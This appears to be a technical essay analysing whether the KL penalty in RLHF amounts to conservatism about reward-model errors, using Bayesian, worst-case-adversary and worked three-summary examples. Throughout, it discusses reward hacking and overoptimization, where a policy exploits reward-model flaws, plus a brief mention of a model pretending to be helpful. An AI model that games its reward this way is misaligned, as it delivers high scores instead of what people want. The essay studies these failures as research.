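# KL penalties to a reference policy as implicit conservatism about reward

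## The KL penalty, the reward model and what conservatism about reward would mean

A KL penalty is a term in a language model's training objective that penalizes the model for moving away from an earlier version of itself. It is a standard part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure that turns a model that continues text into one that follows instructions. During RLHF, the model learns to give responses that score highly according to a second network, the reward model, which predicts which responses people prefer. Because the reward model makes mistakes, a model trained hard enough to maximize its scores tends to learn bad responses that score well.

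Many researchers describe the penalty as protection against errors in the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) calls limiting the consequences of those errors the penalty's main purpose. But the penalty measures only distance from the reference policy and contains no estimate of how wrong the reward might be. So it is an open question whether penalizing distance amounts to caution about the reward and, if so, which errors that caution covers.

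### Learning a reward from comparisons

People are poor at grading text on an absolute scale. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI paper on RLHF, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) first asked labelers to score text from 1 to 10. The scores drifted as the model's text changed during training, so the researchers switched to asking which of several responses was best.

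To turn such choices into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each response y a number U(y) and sets the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ at

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[U(y₁) − U(y₂)])).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead to 95%.

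Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, fitted this formula to people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. They built a reward model by taking a language model that could already write summaries, adding a final layer that outputs a single number, and adjusting the weights to minimize the average of −log P over the choices labelers made. The formula depends only on differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. They set it so that the human-written summaries had an average score of zero.

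A reward model outputs a proxy reward, U. The true reward, V, measures what people really want from a response, and nobody observes it directly. The difference X = U − V is the reward error, and some of it is systematic. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers make small edits that improved summaries, then checked whether their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the improved versions higher. When the edit shortened the summary, the model did so only 62.6% of the time, while a separate group of human judges preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time. X therefore tended to be higher for longer summaries.

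These errors also shift during training. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) point out in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that optimization changes which responses the model gives, and so changes where the reward model has to extrapolate. A reward model that is accurate on the text its labelers read can be badly wrong on the text that training later produces. The policy has overoptimized when the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls. In an early example, Stiennon and colleagues found that with enough optimization, their reward model's scores became negatively correlated with labelers' preferences.

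### The policy, the reference policy and the penalty

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action. A language model is a policy whose actions are tokens (words or pieces of words). Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability π(y) of a whole response y to a given prompt. The reference policy, π_ref, is a fixed policy used for comparison. According to *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), it is usually a frozen copy of the starting model.

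The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far the trained policy has moved from that copy:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), summed over all responses y.

The fraction inside the logarithm is the density ratio, which is how many times more likely a response is under the trained policy than under the reference. KL is the average of its logarithm over the responses that the trained policy gives, and it is zero when the two policies agree. With natural logarithms, KL is measured in nats. If a policy always gives one response, and the reference gives that response one time in a thousand, the KL is log 1000, or 6.9 nats. KL becomes infinite if the trained policy adds a response that the reference never gives, but it rises only modestly if the trained policy stops giving a response that the reference often gives.

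RLHF then looks for the policy that maximizes

E[U] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

where E[U] is the average proxy reward of the policy's responses and β sets the strength of the pull toward the reference. In practice the training code subtracts β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) from the score of each sampled response. Ziegler and colleagues fixed β at 0.1 for news summaries and at 0.03 for Reddit posts. For their style tasks they let β vary during training so as to hold the KL near a target, 10 nats for cheerful text and 6 for descriptive text.

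The KL penalty penalizes distance from a fixed starting model. PPO, the algorithm behind most early RLHF work, also discourages large steps away from a recent version of the policy, which is updated during training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes this part of PPO as a control on how fast the policy changes. It doesn't tie the policy to the starting model, although it does slow the policy's movement away from it.

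### The best policy under the penalty

The objective has an exact solution. Let Z be the sum of π_ref(y)·exp(U(y)/β) over all responses, and define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(U(y)/β) / Z.

Substituting this into the objective and collecting the logarithms gives β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and KL is never negative, so the objective is largest when π = π*. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret π* as a Bayesian posterior with π_ref as its prior.

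The best policy is the reference policy with every probability multiplied by a factor that depends only on the proxy reward and β. It gives nonzero probability to exactly the same responses as the reference, however high or low their proxy rewards. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that as β shrinks toward zero, the policy concentrates on the responses with the highest proxy reward among those the reference supports.

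In practice, training may stop short of the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues ran a test with a known reward and estimated the optimum by reweighting samples from the reference policy. After two million samples, their trained policies were still well below that estimate, though longer training closed most of the gap.

To see how the formula handles a reward error, suppose a model can give only three summaries of a post. The plain one has reference probability 0.70, and its proxy and true rewards are both 1. The good one has reference probability 0.299, and both its rewards are 2. The broken one has reference probability 0.001 and a true reward of 0, but a flaw in the reward model gives it a proxy reward of 5, so its reward error is 5.

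| β | Share of the broken summary | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training (reference) | 0.1% | 1.30 | 1.30 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6% | 1.44 | 1.40 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 3.5% | 1.66 | 1.48 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 51% | 3.40 | 0.87 | 3.03 |
| 0.25 | 99.8% | 4.99 | 0.004 | 6.88 |

At β = 1 the penalty seems to work. The policy has moved from the plain summary toward the good one, the broken one remains rare, and true reward has risen from 1.30 to 1.48. When β is halved, the broken summary has about 51% of the probability and true reward falls to 0.87, well below its value before training. Proxy reward rises with each row of the table, so a developer who watched only that column would have no warning.

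The reference policy makes the good summary 299 times as likely as the broken one. The optimal policy multiplies the broken summary's relative odds by exp(3/β), because its score is 3 points higher. That factor is about 20 at β = 1 and about 403 at β = 0.5, and the broken summary becomes the more likely of the two once β falls below about 0.53. Whether the penalty protects against the broken summary therefore depends on how rare that summary is under the reference, how large the reward error is, and the choice of β. A developer knows β and can compute the reference probability of any given response, but doesn't know the size of the error.

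### Why researchers introduced the penalty

The penalty predates RLHF for large language models, and doubt about the reward was one of several early motives for using it. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a network on melodies and then rewarded it for obeying rules of music theory. They borrowed their objective from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximizes reward but is penalized for deviating from a prior policy. The phrase "conservative fine-tuning" in their subtitle refers to preserving what the network had learned from data and the variety of its output, not to guarding against reward errors. They did add that hand-written rewards often deserve only partial trust.

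In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) trained a chatbot on a fixed record of past conversations, without letting it try new replies during training. Their method estimated the future reward of each possible next word and favored the highest estimate. Where the record had few examples, the estimates were noisy, and choosing the highest systematically favored overestimates. A KL penalty kept the chatbot near realistic replies, which the record was likely to cover. Separately from the KL penalty, the system also applied an explicit discount for uncertainty. It ran the value network several times with random parts switched off, a technique called dropout, and used the lowest answer, so disagreement between the runs lowered the estimate.

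Ziegler and colleagues brought the penalty to RLHF on a pretrained language model and gave three reasons for it. It acts as a bonus for variety, and it keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. In their style tasks, it was also part of the task, because labelers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent. Without it, the model produced strings of repeated words and exclamation marks. Stiennon and colleagues kept the first two reasons. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) lists the usual reasons as stable results, fluency and less reward hacking, in which the policy earns a high proxy reward by exploiting errors in that reward.

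These purposes are often listed in a single sentence, but they are distinct. Korbak and colleagues observe that a policy trained on reward alone puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. A developer who wants varied output therefore has a reason to keep the penalty even when the reward has no error. Stability is a separate purpose that concerns how training behaves along the way, and PPO's limit on step size already provides some of it.

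Ziegler and colleagues report that a bug at OpenAI reversed the sign of the reward in one training run, while the KL penalty kept pulling the model toward natural language. Labelers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon produced nothing else, whatever the prompt, and it did so in coherent prose. The penalty had preserved the quality of the language without protecting against the reversed reward. One extreme error settles little about ordinary ones, but this case does show that fluent output is not a sign that the penalty is containing the reward's mistakes.

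### Three tests of reward conservatism

Reward conservatism, more often called pessimism in the literature, means valuing a response below its estimated reward, with a larger discount when the estimate is more uncertain. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) defines it similarly and adds that an ordinary reward model provides no basis for the discount, because it outputs one score per response with no measure of confidence.

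*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020), a paper on learning from fixed data, gives the clearest account of what such a discount should achieve. It compares two kinds of cautious method. An uncertainty-aware method subtracts an estimate of how wrong each value could be. A proximal method subtracts a penalty for departing from the behavior that produced the data. The KL penalty resembles the proximal kind, although the paper analyzes total variation distance instead of KL. The comparison suggests three questions to ask about any penalty described as conservative about reward.

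Conservatism about reward requires a penalty that grows where the reward is less well known. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) gives a strict version of this requirement, in which each action needs a bound that, with high probability, is at least as large as the error in its estimated value. For an action that never occurs in the data, the bound is at least as large as the highest value the action could have. The KL penalty, β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), uses the reference probability in place of this bound. That makes some sense if labelers compared responses drawn from the reference, since responses that are rare there are also rare in the data. It makes less sense when the comparisons come from elsewhere, as they did for Stiennon and colleagues, who used responses from the current policy, the initial policy, human-written summaries and various baselines. Buckman and colleagues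 show that a proximal penalty is an uncertainty-aware penalty with the crudest possible uncertainty estimate, which assumes the maximum error for every action. They conceded that in 2020 nobody could compute a better estimate for neural networks.

The KL penalty does not weaken when the reward is known. Suppose the rare summary among the three really does have a reward of 5, and a thousand careful labelers have confirmed it. At β = 1, the optimum still gives that summary 3.5% of the mass, and the penalty still subtracts 3.55 from its score, exactly as when the summary was broken. Buckman and colleagues found that the penalty in their proximal methods persists in the same way. In a small gridworld, they increased the data from one sample to 200,000. The uncertainty-aware method approached the best policy, but the proximal one did not, because its penalty remained even after the data had completely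 determined the environment. A lasting pull toward the reference may be just what a developer who wants variety needs, but it then serves a purpose other than reward conservatism.

Buckman and colleagues prove a bound on the loss from picking the option with the highest proxy value. The true value of that option falls short of the best by at most the sum of two terms: the best true value minus the best proxy value, and the largest overestimate among all the options. A single badly overrated option is enough to make the second term large. In RLHF, the options are policies and the proxy value is the penalized objective, so the overestimate for a policy π is E[X] − β·KL(π‖π_ref), where X is the proxy reward minus the true reward, averaged over that policy's responses. For the bound to limit the loss from reward error, the penalty has to keep this overestimate small for every policy.

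In the original example, where the rare summary is broken, the best policy always gives the good summary and earns 2. At β = 1, the two terms are 0.55 and 0.14, so the inequality guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.69. The actual shortfall is 0.52. At β = 0.5, the first term falls to 0.11, but the largest overestimate rises to 1.57, so the guarantee weakens to 1.68, against an actual shortfall of 1.13. A very large β makes the overestimate almost disappear, but it also keeps the policy close to the reference, whose own shortfall is 0.70. A bound on the loss is therefore useful only if it leaves room for improvement. At β = 1, the guaranteed maximum shortfall is about 0.01 below the reference's shortfall.

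## The view that the penalty is a Bayesian prior

Bayesian inference uses evidence to update a prior probability to a posterior one. Korbak and colleagues argue that viewing the best policy as such a posterior explains why the KL penalty belongs in the objective. Whether this view also implies caution about the reward depends on what the prior is about. It seems to imply caution because a prior usually stops weak evidence from carrying too much weight.

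### Collapse onto the best-scoring text

Korbak and colleagues first consider training without the penalty, where the best policy gives only the top-scoring response. They call this distribution collapse. The forum version of their paper, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, gives the example of a model that earned a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 for anything else. Infinitely many sentences qualify, and repeating the word earned no extra reward, but the model ended up producing repetitive text that mentioned Paris as often as possible.

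Collapse differs from reward hacking because it happens even with a perfect reward, and from poor exploration because trying every text would not prevent it. Korbak and colleagues consider it a defect because a full distribution can represent the model's uncertainty, and because the single most likely text is often poor.

Not everyone agrees that the loss of variety is a defect. One commenter on the forum post replied that the best action is not random, and that a developer who wants ten different answers should reward difference directly. Another argued that in a maze, taking the shortest path is better than spreading probability over several short ones. A reply in the same thread suggested that it depends on whether the developer wants a decision-maker or a model of human text. This dispute is about variety, not errors in the reward.

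### From reward maximization to Bayes' rule

The derivation uses a framework called control as inference, which *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) describes for reinforcement learning in general. The framework turns the question "which action earns the most?" into "given that the outcome was optimal, which action probably led to it?"

Since the zero point of the reward is arbitrary, shift U so that its highest value is zero. Then introduce a yes-or-no variable O, for optimality, and define

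P(O = 1 | y) = exp(U(y)/β).

The shift keeps this number between 0 and 1, so it can serve as a probability. Now take π_ref(y) as the prior probability of response y. Bayes' rule gives

P(y | O = 1) = π_ref(y) · exp(U(y)/β) / Z,

where Z = P(O = 1) is the sum of the numerator over all responses. This is π*, the best policy under the KL penalty.

Nobody can add up that sum over every possible text, and a network may be unable to represent the posterior exactly. Variational inference gets around this by searching among the distributions a network can represent for the one closest to the posterior. For any policy π,

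log P(O = 1) = log Σ π(y) · [π_ref(y) · exp(U(y)/β) / π(y)]
≥ Σ π(y) · log[π_ref(y) · exp(U(y)/β) / π(y)]
= E[U]/β − KL(π‖π_ref).

The second line follows from Jensen's inequality. The logarithm is concave, so the log of an average is at least the average of the logs. Multiplying the last line by β gives the RLHF objective. The gap between the two sides of the inequality is KL(π‖π*), so raising the objective moves the policy closer to the posterior.

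The posterior has a plain meaning when U is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive and β = 1. It is then the distribution of texts the reference model would write, given that the text is inoffensive.

Korbak and colleagues see the main benefit of this view as separating the choice of a target distribution from the method of approximating it. Reinforcement learning is only one such method. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) approximates the same posterior without training the language model. It runs a closed commercial model on several attempts at a task in parallel, uses a small value network to estimate which attempts are going well, then drops weak attempts and copies promising ones. On three agent benchmarks it beat prompting, and with enough computation it also beat GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

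The equivalence is useful in practice, and it also shows how a reward error affects training. Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing a bad target distribution from approximating a good one badly. An error in U makes the target itself wrong, so a better sampler or a longer training run brings the policy closer to a distribution that contains the error.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) points out that approximating the posterior π* by minimizing KL(π‖π*) tends to concentrate a policy on some of the posterior's peaks, so the trained model can lose variety. Minimizing KL(π*‖π) would push the policy to cover every peak, but it requires samples from the posterior. Korbak and colleagues cite Generative Distributional Control, which minimizes this second divergence. It is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, yet its results are comparable to those of RLHF, whereas reinforcement learning without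 a KL term degenerates. Korbak and colleagues conclude that RLHF works more because it matches a distribution than because it maximizes reward. This is decent evidence about fluency and variety, but it doesn't show what happens when the target distribution is wrong.

### A prior over texts, not over rewards

A prior over the reward would assign probabilities to the possible values of V(y) for each response y. It might put the true reward of a strange summary anywhere between −2 and 3, and labelers' comparisons would then narrow the range. π_ref gives only the probability that the reference model writes y, not the probabilities of different values of V(y).

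In the earlier example with three summaries, the broken summary's low reference probability measures only how rarely the reference model writes such a summary. It doesn't reduce confidence in the summary's proxy reward of 5, which enters the evidence term unadjusted.

The evidence is also odd. Ordinary inference updates on observed data, but this derivation assumes that O = 1 without anyone observing it. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) make this complaint about control as inference generally in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*. They show that its "posterior" need not be close to the probability that an action is best, given what the agent has learned so far. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) calls the exponential likelihood a peculiar and arbitrary choice that caught on because the mathematics is convenient. Both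 papers object that control as inference leaves out epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data would reduce.

The posterior does not account for how well supported each score is, and this omission matters for all three tests of reward conservatism. Two responses can have the same reference probability and the same score of 2, even though a thousand careful comparisons support one score and the other is extrapolated from a different kind of text. The posterior gives both responses the same probability, so the penalty does not grow where the reward is less well known.

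The penalty also does not shrink as the reward becomes certain, as the earlier example showed. A statistician's prior about a coin's bias hardly matters after a thousand tosses, but in RLHF the weight on U stays at 1/β no matter how many comparisons labelers make.

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) found that a KL penalty worked well on one task and badly on another. The experiments trained a small Qwen model on tasks where a program can verify a solution, and compared the penalty with a method that rehearses verified solutions from earlier in training. On a task called PantryPlan, with β = 0.3, the model's diversity score was 0.931, close to the starting model's 0.91, and at least one of eight attempts succeeded 82.5% of the time, against 79.7% for rehearsal. On a task called MathIR, the same β reduced success within eight attempts to 20.7%, against 81.6% for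 rehearsal. A theoretical analysis, *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), similarly finds that the penalty preserves diversity if the base model is reasonably capable, but lowers accuracy in training.

The remaining test is whether the penalty limits the damage from an overrated response. In the summary example, the policy at β = 0.5 was the exact posterior, yet it did worse than the reference. The derivation does not guarantee that the posterior will improve on the reference.

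Korbak and colleagues concede several of these limits. They take the reward model as given, although they note that policies can exploit its weaknesses. Their account does not explain why expected reward rises roughly with the square root of KL during RLHF, as Bai and colleagues reported in 2022. They also say that it offers little guidance on choosing hyperparameters. The most important hyperparameter for caution about reward is β, with which the developer sets how strongly the reward moves the prior, whereas in ordinary Bayesian work that strength depends on the number and reliability of the observations.

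### Training as conditioning

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, use the equivalence differently. They think of a pretrained language model as a predictor of text and want to get useful work from it by conditioning, which means supplying an observation and letting the model predict what goes with it. RLHF might also condition the model, through a reward. Under their "RLHF conditioning hypothesis", the trained model is still a predictor operating under some condition, rather than an agent with its own goals. They consider this plausible but uncertain, and see the KL penalty as a way to make it more likely. In their reading, β sets the strength of the update, and removing the penalty amounts to taking the reward as absolute truth.

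The mathematics doesn't establish the hypothesis. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) distinguishes the equivalence, which describes the optimum of the objective, from the hypothesis, which describes the networks that training produces in practice. Even if the hypothesis is true, the reward may not determine which condition applies. Hubinger and colleagues note that a reward for helpfulness fits "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful" equally well.

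Their practical advice is more useful for dealing with reward errors. They suggest asking people for the probability that a response has some property and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward. If that isn't possible, they suggest at least bounding the reward.

This helps because it limits how much more likely a misjudged response can become. Let p(y) be the estimated probability, U(y) = log p(y), and β = 1. The best policy is then π_ref(y)·p(y)/p̄, where p̄ is the average of p under the reference. Since p(y) cannot exceed 1, no response can become more than 1/p̄ times as likely as it was under the reference. If p̄ is 0.3, the limit is a factor of about 3.3, so a bad response with a reference probability of 0.1% can't rise above about 0.33%, however badly people misjudge it.

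Together, the ceiling on the reward and the prior protect against overrated responses, but a standard reward model has no such ceiling. The protection also weakens at the small values of β common in practice. Setting β = 0.1 raises p to the tenth power, which would make sense if ten independent judges had each reached the same verdict, but with only one judge it counts the same evidence ten times.

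### Averaging over an uncertain reward

A defender of the Bayesian reading might answer that the missing uncertainty is easy to add, but adding it makes the policy less cautious. Hahami and colleagues showed this by replacing the single score for each response with a probability distribution over possible rewards r and applying Bayes' rule.

If the reward is uncertain, the probability of optimality is an average over its possible values:

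P(O = 1 | y) = E[exp(r/β)].

To find the ordinary reward that would lead to the same policy, set exp(r̃/β) equal to this average and solve:

r̃ = β·log E[exp(r/β)].

When the uncertainty is Gaussian, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this becomes

r̃ = μ + σ²/(2β).

Uncertainty raises the effective reward. For a response with μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, when β = 0.1, the bonus is 0.25/0.2 = 1.25, so the effective reward is 2.25. The optimal policy gives this response about 268,000 times as often as one with the same reference probability whose reward is known to be exactly 1.

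The cause is again Jensen's inequality, this time for the exponential, which curves upward. Suppose the reward is either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability. At β = 0.1, the two exponentials are about 148 and 3.27 million. Their average is about 1.63 million, which corresponds to a reward of 1.43, although the mean reward is 1. The higher reward supplies nearly all of the average.

The Gaussian case is more extreme because a Gaussian has no upper limit. Weighting it by exp(r/β) moves its center to μ + σ²/β, which here is 3.5. That is five standard deviations above the mean, a level that the reward has about one chance in 3.5 million of exceeding. (Hahami and colleagues add that with an unbounded distribution exp(r/β) can exceed 1, so calling it a probability is only informal, though the formula for r̃ still holds.)

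The bonus arises only if the reward is exponentiated before it is averaged. A developer who maximizes the expected value of the penalized objective averages first, so the effective reward is μ, with neither a bonus nor a discount. To get a discount, Hahami and colleagues have to replace Bayesian averaging with a worst-case argument, which reverses the signs in the formula.

The problem also affects ordinary RLHF to some extent, even though it uses only one score per response. In a simple example, the responses fall into two large groups, each with half the reference probability, and every response has a true reward of 1. The reward model scores the first group exactly, but its scores for the second have independent Gaussian errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The optimal policy gives the second group about 62% of the probability at β = 0.5 and about 88% at β = 0.25. Overrated responses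 gain more probability than underrated ones lose, so the second group as a whole receives the bonus in Hahami and colleagues' formula. Optimization therefore raises the proxy reward without changing the true reward.

Researchers elsewhere in reinforcement learning want this optimism. *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023) builds on a method called K-learning, whose exponential utility "converts uncertainties to value". O'Donoghue and colleagues illustrate the appeal with a small problem. One action always gives a reward of 1, another always gives +2 or always gives −2, and many others give slightly less than 1. An agent that looks only at average rewards estimates 0 for the unknown action and seldom tries it. Averaging the exponential over the agent's uncertainty makes the unknown action attractive. One try loses at most 3 compared with the safe choice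 and reveals which reward the action always gives. K-learning's bonus for an action also shrinks each time the agent tries it.

Optimism about uncertain rewards helps only if developers collect new comparisons on the policy's current outputs and retrain the reward model. RLHF usually lacks this step. The reward model stays frozen while the policy trains, so sampling a response whose reward is uncertain returns the same estimate as before and provides no new information about the true reward. One commenter on the forum post valued the KL penalty because it encourages exploration and slows the policy enough for the reward model to keep up. That is a sensible use of the penalty, but the protection comes from retraining on the new comparisons.

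### What a prior learned from human text could add

Defenders of the Bayesian view can best reply by dropping the claim that π_ref is a prior over rewards and arguing that it still carries information about them. Korbak argues in his thesis that nobody can be sure of having the right reward function, but internet text holds a lot of implicit information about what people prefer. He says a model that stays close to that text is more likely to act in ways people can understand, and less likely to do something no human would think of. The discussion under the forum post also includes the practical argument that a reward model's task is easier if it only has to judge text resembling human writing, rather than arbitrary strings.

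How strong would this information have to be? Expanding the KL term turns the RLHF objective into

E[U + β·log π_ref] + β·(entropy of π),

where entropy measures the variety of the policy's responses. Apart from the bonus for variety, training therefore treats U + β·log π_ref as its estimate of the true reward. For that estimate to be right, up to a constant, the expected reward error has to grow by β for every nat of improbability under the reference. In other words, each tenfold drop in reference probability has to go with about 2.3β more overestimation. Labelers could check this by rating responses that have equal proxy rewards but different reference probabilities.

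A single β can correct every comparison only if rarity under the reference predicts the reward model's error at the same rate everywhere. The three summaries show how demanding this condition is. The reference makes the good summary 299 times as likely as the broken one, a difference of 5.7 nats, and the reward model overrates the broken one by 5 points. A β of about 0.88 cancels that error. But the reference also makes the plain summary 2.3 times as likely as the good one, and the reward model scores both correctly, so the same β reduces the good summary's correct lead over the plain one from 1 point to about 0.25.

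In some cases the prior clearly favors the worse response. Korbak himself lists offensive language and common falsehoods among the things language models pick up from the internet. A popular misconception can be far more probable under the reference than its correction, and a correct proof of a hard theorem can be less probable than many plausible wrong ones. The reply is much stronger for gibberish and bizarre text, which people rarely write or want.

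## The view that the penalty guards against worst-case reward errors

The Bayesian view doesn't address reward errors because its prior is over texts. Other researchers argue that the penalty is conservative without treating the reference policy as a belief. They rely on the fact that maximizing reward minus a KL penalty is equivalent to maximizing the lowest average reward an imaginary adversary could impose, if a budget limits how far the adversary can lower each response's reward. In *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward changes the budget allows.

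If the adversary could have produced the true reward, the policy earns at least as much true reward as the value of its penalized objective. This guarantee is the best formal argument for calling the penalty conservative, but its usefulness depends on whether the errors of actual reward models fall within the adversary's budget.

### The penalty as a worst case

Suppose the model gives a single response and the task ends. Let Δ(y) be the amount the adversary subtracts from the proxy reward of response y, with a negative Δ(y) meaning an increase. The budget is

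E_ref[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ 1,

where E_ref is the average over the reference policy's responses. The identity is then

max over π of {E_π[U] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)} = max over π of {min over allowed Δ of E_π[U − Δ]},

where E_π is the average over the trained policy's responses.

Brekelmans and colleagues prove a general version, which also covers tasks with many steps, using convex duality. For a single response, a short proof needs only the fact that KL is never negative. Take any Δ, write M for E_ref[exp(Δ/β)], and define a new distribution q(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(Δ(y)/β)/M. Expanding the logarithm in KL(π‖q) gives

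0 ≤ KL(π‖q) = KL(π‖π_ref) − E_π[Δ]/β + log M,

and therefore

E_π[Δ] ≤ β·KL(π‖π_ref) + β·log M.

The budget keeps M at or below 1, so log M is at most zero and the adversary can lower the policy's average reward by at most β·KL(π‖π_ref). It can also reach that limit. Choosing

Δ(y) = β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

makes M exactly 1, and the average of this Δ over the policy's responses is β·KL(π‖π_ref). The worst case for any policy is therefore its average proxy reward minus the KL penalty. Since this holds for every policy, the policy that maximizes one side of the identity also maximizes the other.

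The adversary does the most damage by subtracting from each response's reward the same amount that the KL penalty subtracts during training. This lowers the reward most for responses that training has made much more likely, and raises it for those that training has made less likely.

The adversary must raise some rewards to lower others. Because the exponential curves upward, any Δ within the budget averages zero or less under the reference policy, so the adversary cannot reduce that policy's average reward. Guarding against the worst case therefore means trusting the proxy's average score on reference responses and doubting only what the policy gains by moving away from the reference.

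### The worst case for the three summaries

Substituting the formula for the best policy, π*, into the worst-case reduction gives Δ(y) = U(y) − β·log Z, so every response has the same reward after the reduction, β·log Z. Game theorists call this an indifference condition. When a player's best strategy mixes several options, the opponent's best reply must leave those options equally attractive, or the player would drop the worse ones.

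The three summaries from the earlier example satisfy the condition at both values of β:

| Summary | Proxy reward | Actual error | Worst-case reduction, β = 1 | Reward left, β = 1 | Worst-case reduction, β = 0.5 | Reward left, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 0 | −0.45 | 1.45 | −0.89 | 1.89 |
| Good | 2 | 0 | 0.55 | 1.45 | 0.11 | 1.89 |
| Broken | 5 | 5 | 3.55 | 1.45 | 3.11 | 1.89 |

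The budget constraint is also satisfied, because weighting exp(Δ/β) by the reference probabilities gives the policy's probabilities, which sum to 1. The remaining reward equals the penalized objective. At β = 1, the mean proxy reward is 1.66 and the penalty is 0.21, which leaves 1.45.

The worst-case errors are very different from the actual ones. The adversary lowers the reward of the good summary, which the reward model scored correctly, and lowers the reward of the broken summary by less than the true error of 5. At the optimum, the reduction equals the proxy reward minus a constant, so higher scores are reduced more, whether or not there is any reason to doubt them.

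### How general the result is

The game against an imaginary adversary is older than RLHF. In *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega and Lee (2014) modeled an agent with too few resources to evaluate every option by adding a KL penalty for leaving a prior policy. They proved that this agent behaves as if an adversary could reduce the payoffs of its choices, subject to a penalty that grows exponentially with the reduction. They also proved the indifference condition. They explained random behavior as a form of protection, because an agent that always picks one option exposes itself to a large loss on that option. They treated only single decisions and did not describe the set of rewards the agent is protected against.

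Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, analyzed a related method that gives the agent a bonus for varied behavior instead of a penalty for leaving a reference. They showed that its objective equals a worst case over a set of rewards, and that it also gives a lower bound on performance when the environment changes, provided the agent trains on a suitably pessimistic version of the reward. In one test, they trained a simulated robot to push an object to a goal and then put an obstacle in the way. The policy trained with the bonus had learned many routes and often got around the obstacle, while the policy trained without it nearly always hit the obstacle. This shows that variety helps when the environment changes, but it is weaker evidence that variety helps when the reward was wrong from the start.

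Brekelmans and colleagues found a flaw in how the entropy analysis describes its adversary. Without a reference policy in the formula, the adversary's worst-case change, which is subtracted from the reward, is β·log π(y). Probabilities never exceed 1, so this change is never positive and the adversary can only raise rewards. The "robustness" therefore covers only cases where the true reward is higher than the specified one, which aren't a concern. Measuring distance from a uniform reference gives the same best policy but adds a constant to the objective, and the adversary can then lower some rewards and raise others. The guarantee therefore depends on constants that don't affect what the policy learns.

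The duality extends beyond KL. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved that any convex penalty on a policy corresponds to an adversary who is penalized for changing the reward. They also proved that the best policy under the penalty is optimal for the worst-case reward with no penalty. In the three-summary example, the second result is true but barely informative, because all three summaries have the same worst-case reward and so every policy maximizes it.

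The first result is a reason for caution about the word "robust". A penalty on the number of commas is also convex, so it too amounts to planning for a worst case, in which commas are worth less than the reward model estimates. Having an adversary is evidence that a penalty is conservative about reward only if the adversary's options resemble the mistakes that reward models make.

Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, started with a set of rewards that the designer considers possible and derived the penalty that protects against the worst of them. This is the more natural direction for someone worried about errors. For example, if the rewards can lie anywhere within a fixed distance of the estimate, the penalty is that distance times the length of the policy's vector of probabilities. They could also recover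 the KL penalty, but only from a set that changes with the policy, in which each reward can fall by at most β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Brekelmans and colleagues obtained a larger set by letting the adversary offset a bigger cut on one response with increases on others.

Derman and colleagues also showed that using penalties can be much faster than computing the worst case explicitly. On a five-by-five grid, evaluating one policy against the worst possible rewards and movement rules took 54.8 seconds by direct optimization and 0.02 seconds with the equivalent penalties. A penalty on the policy alone covers only uncertainty about the reward, so they added a second penalty, on the value function, to cover uncertainty about the movement rules.

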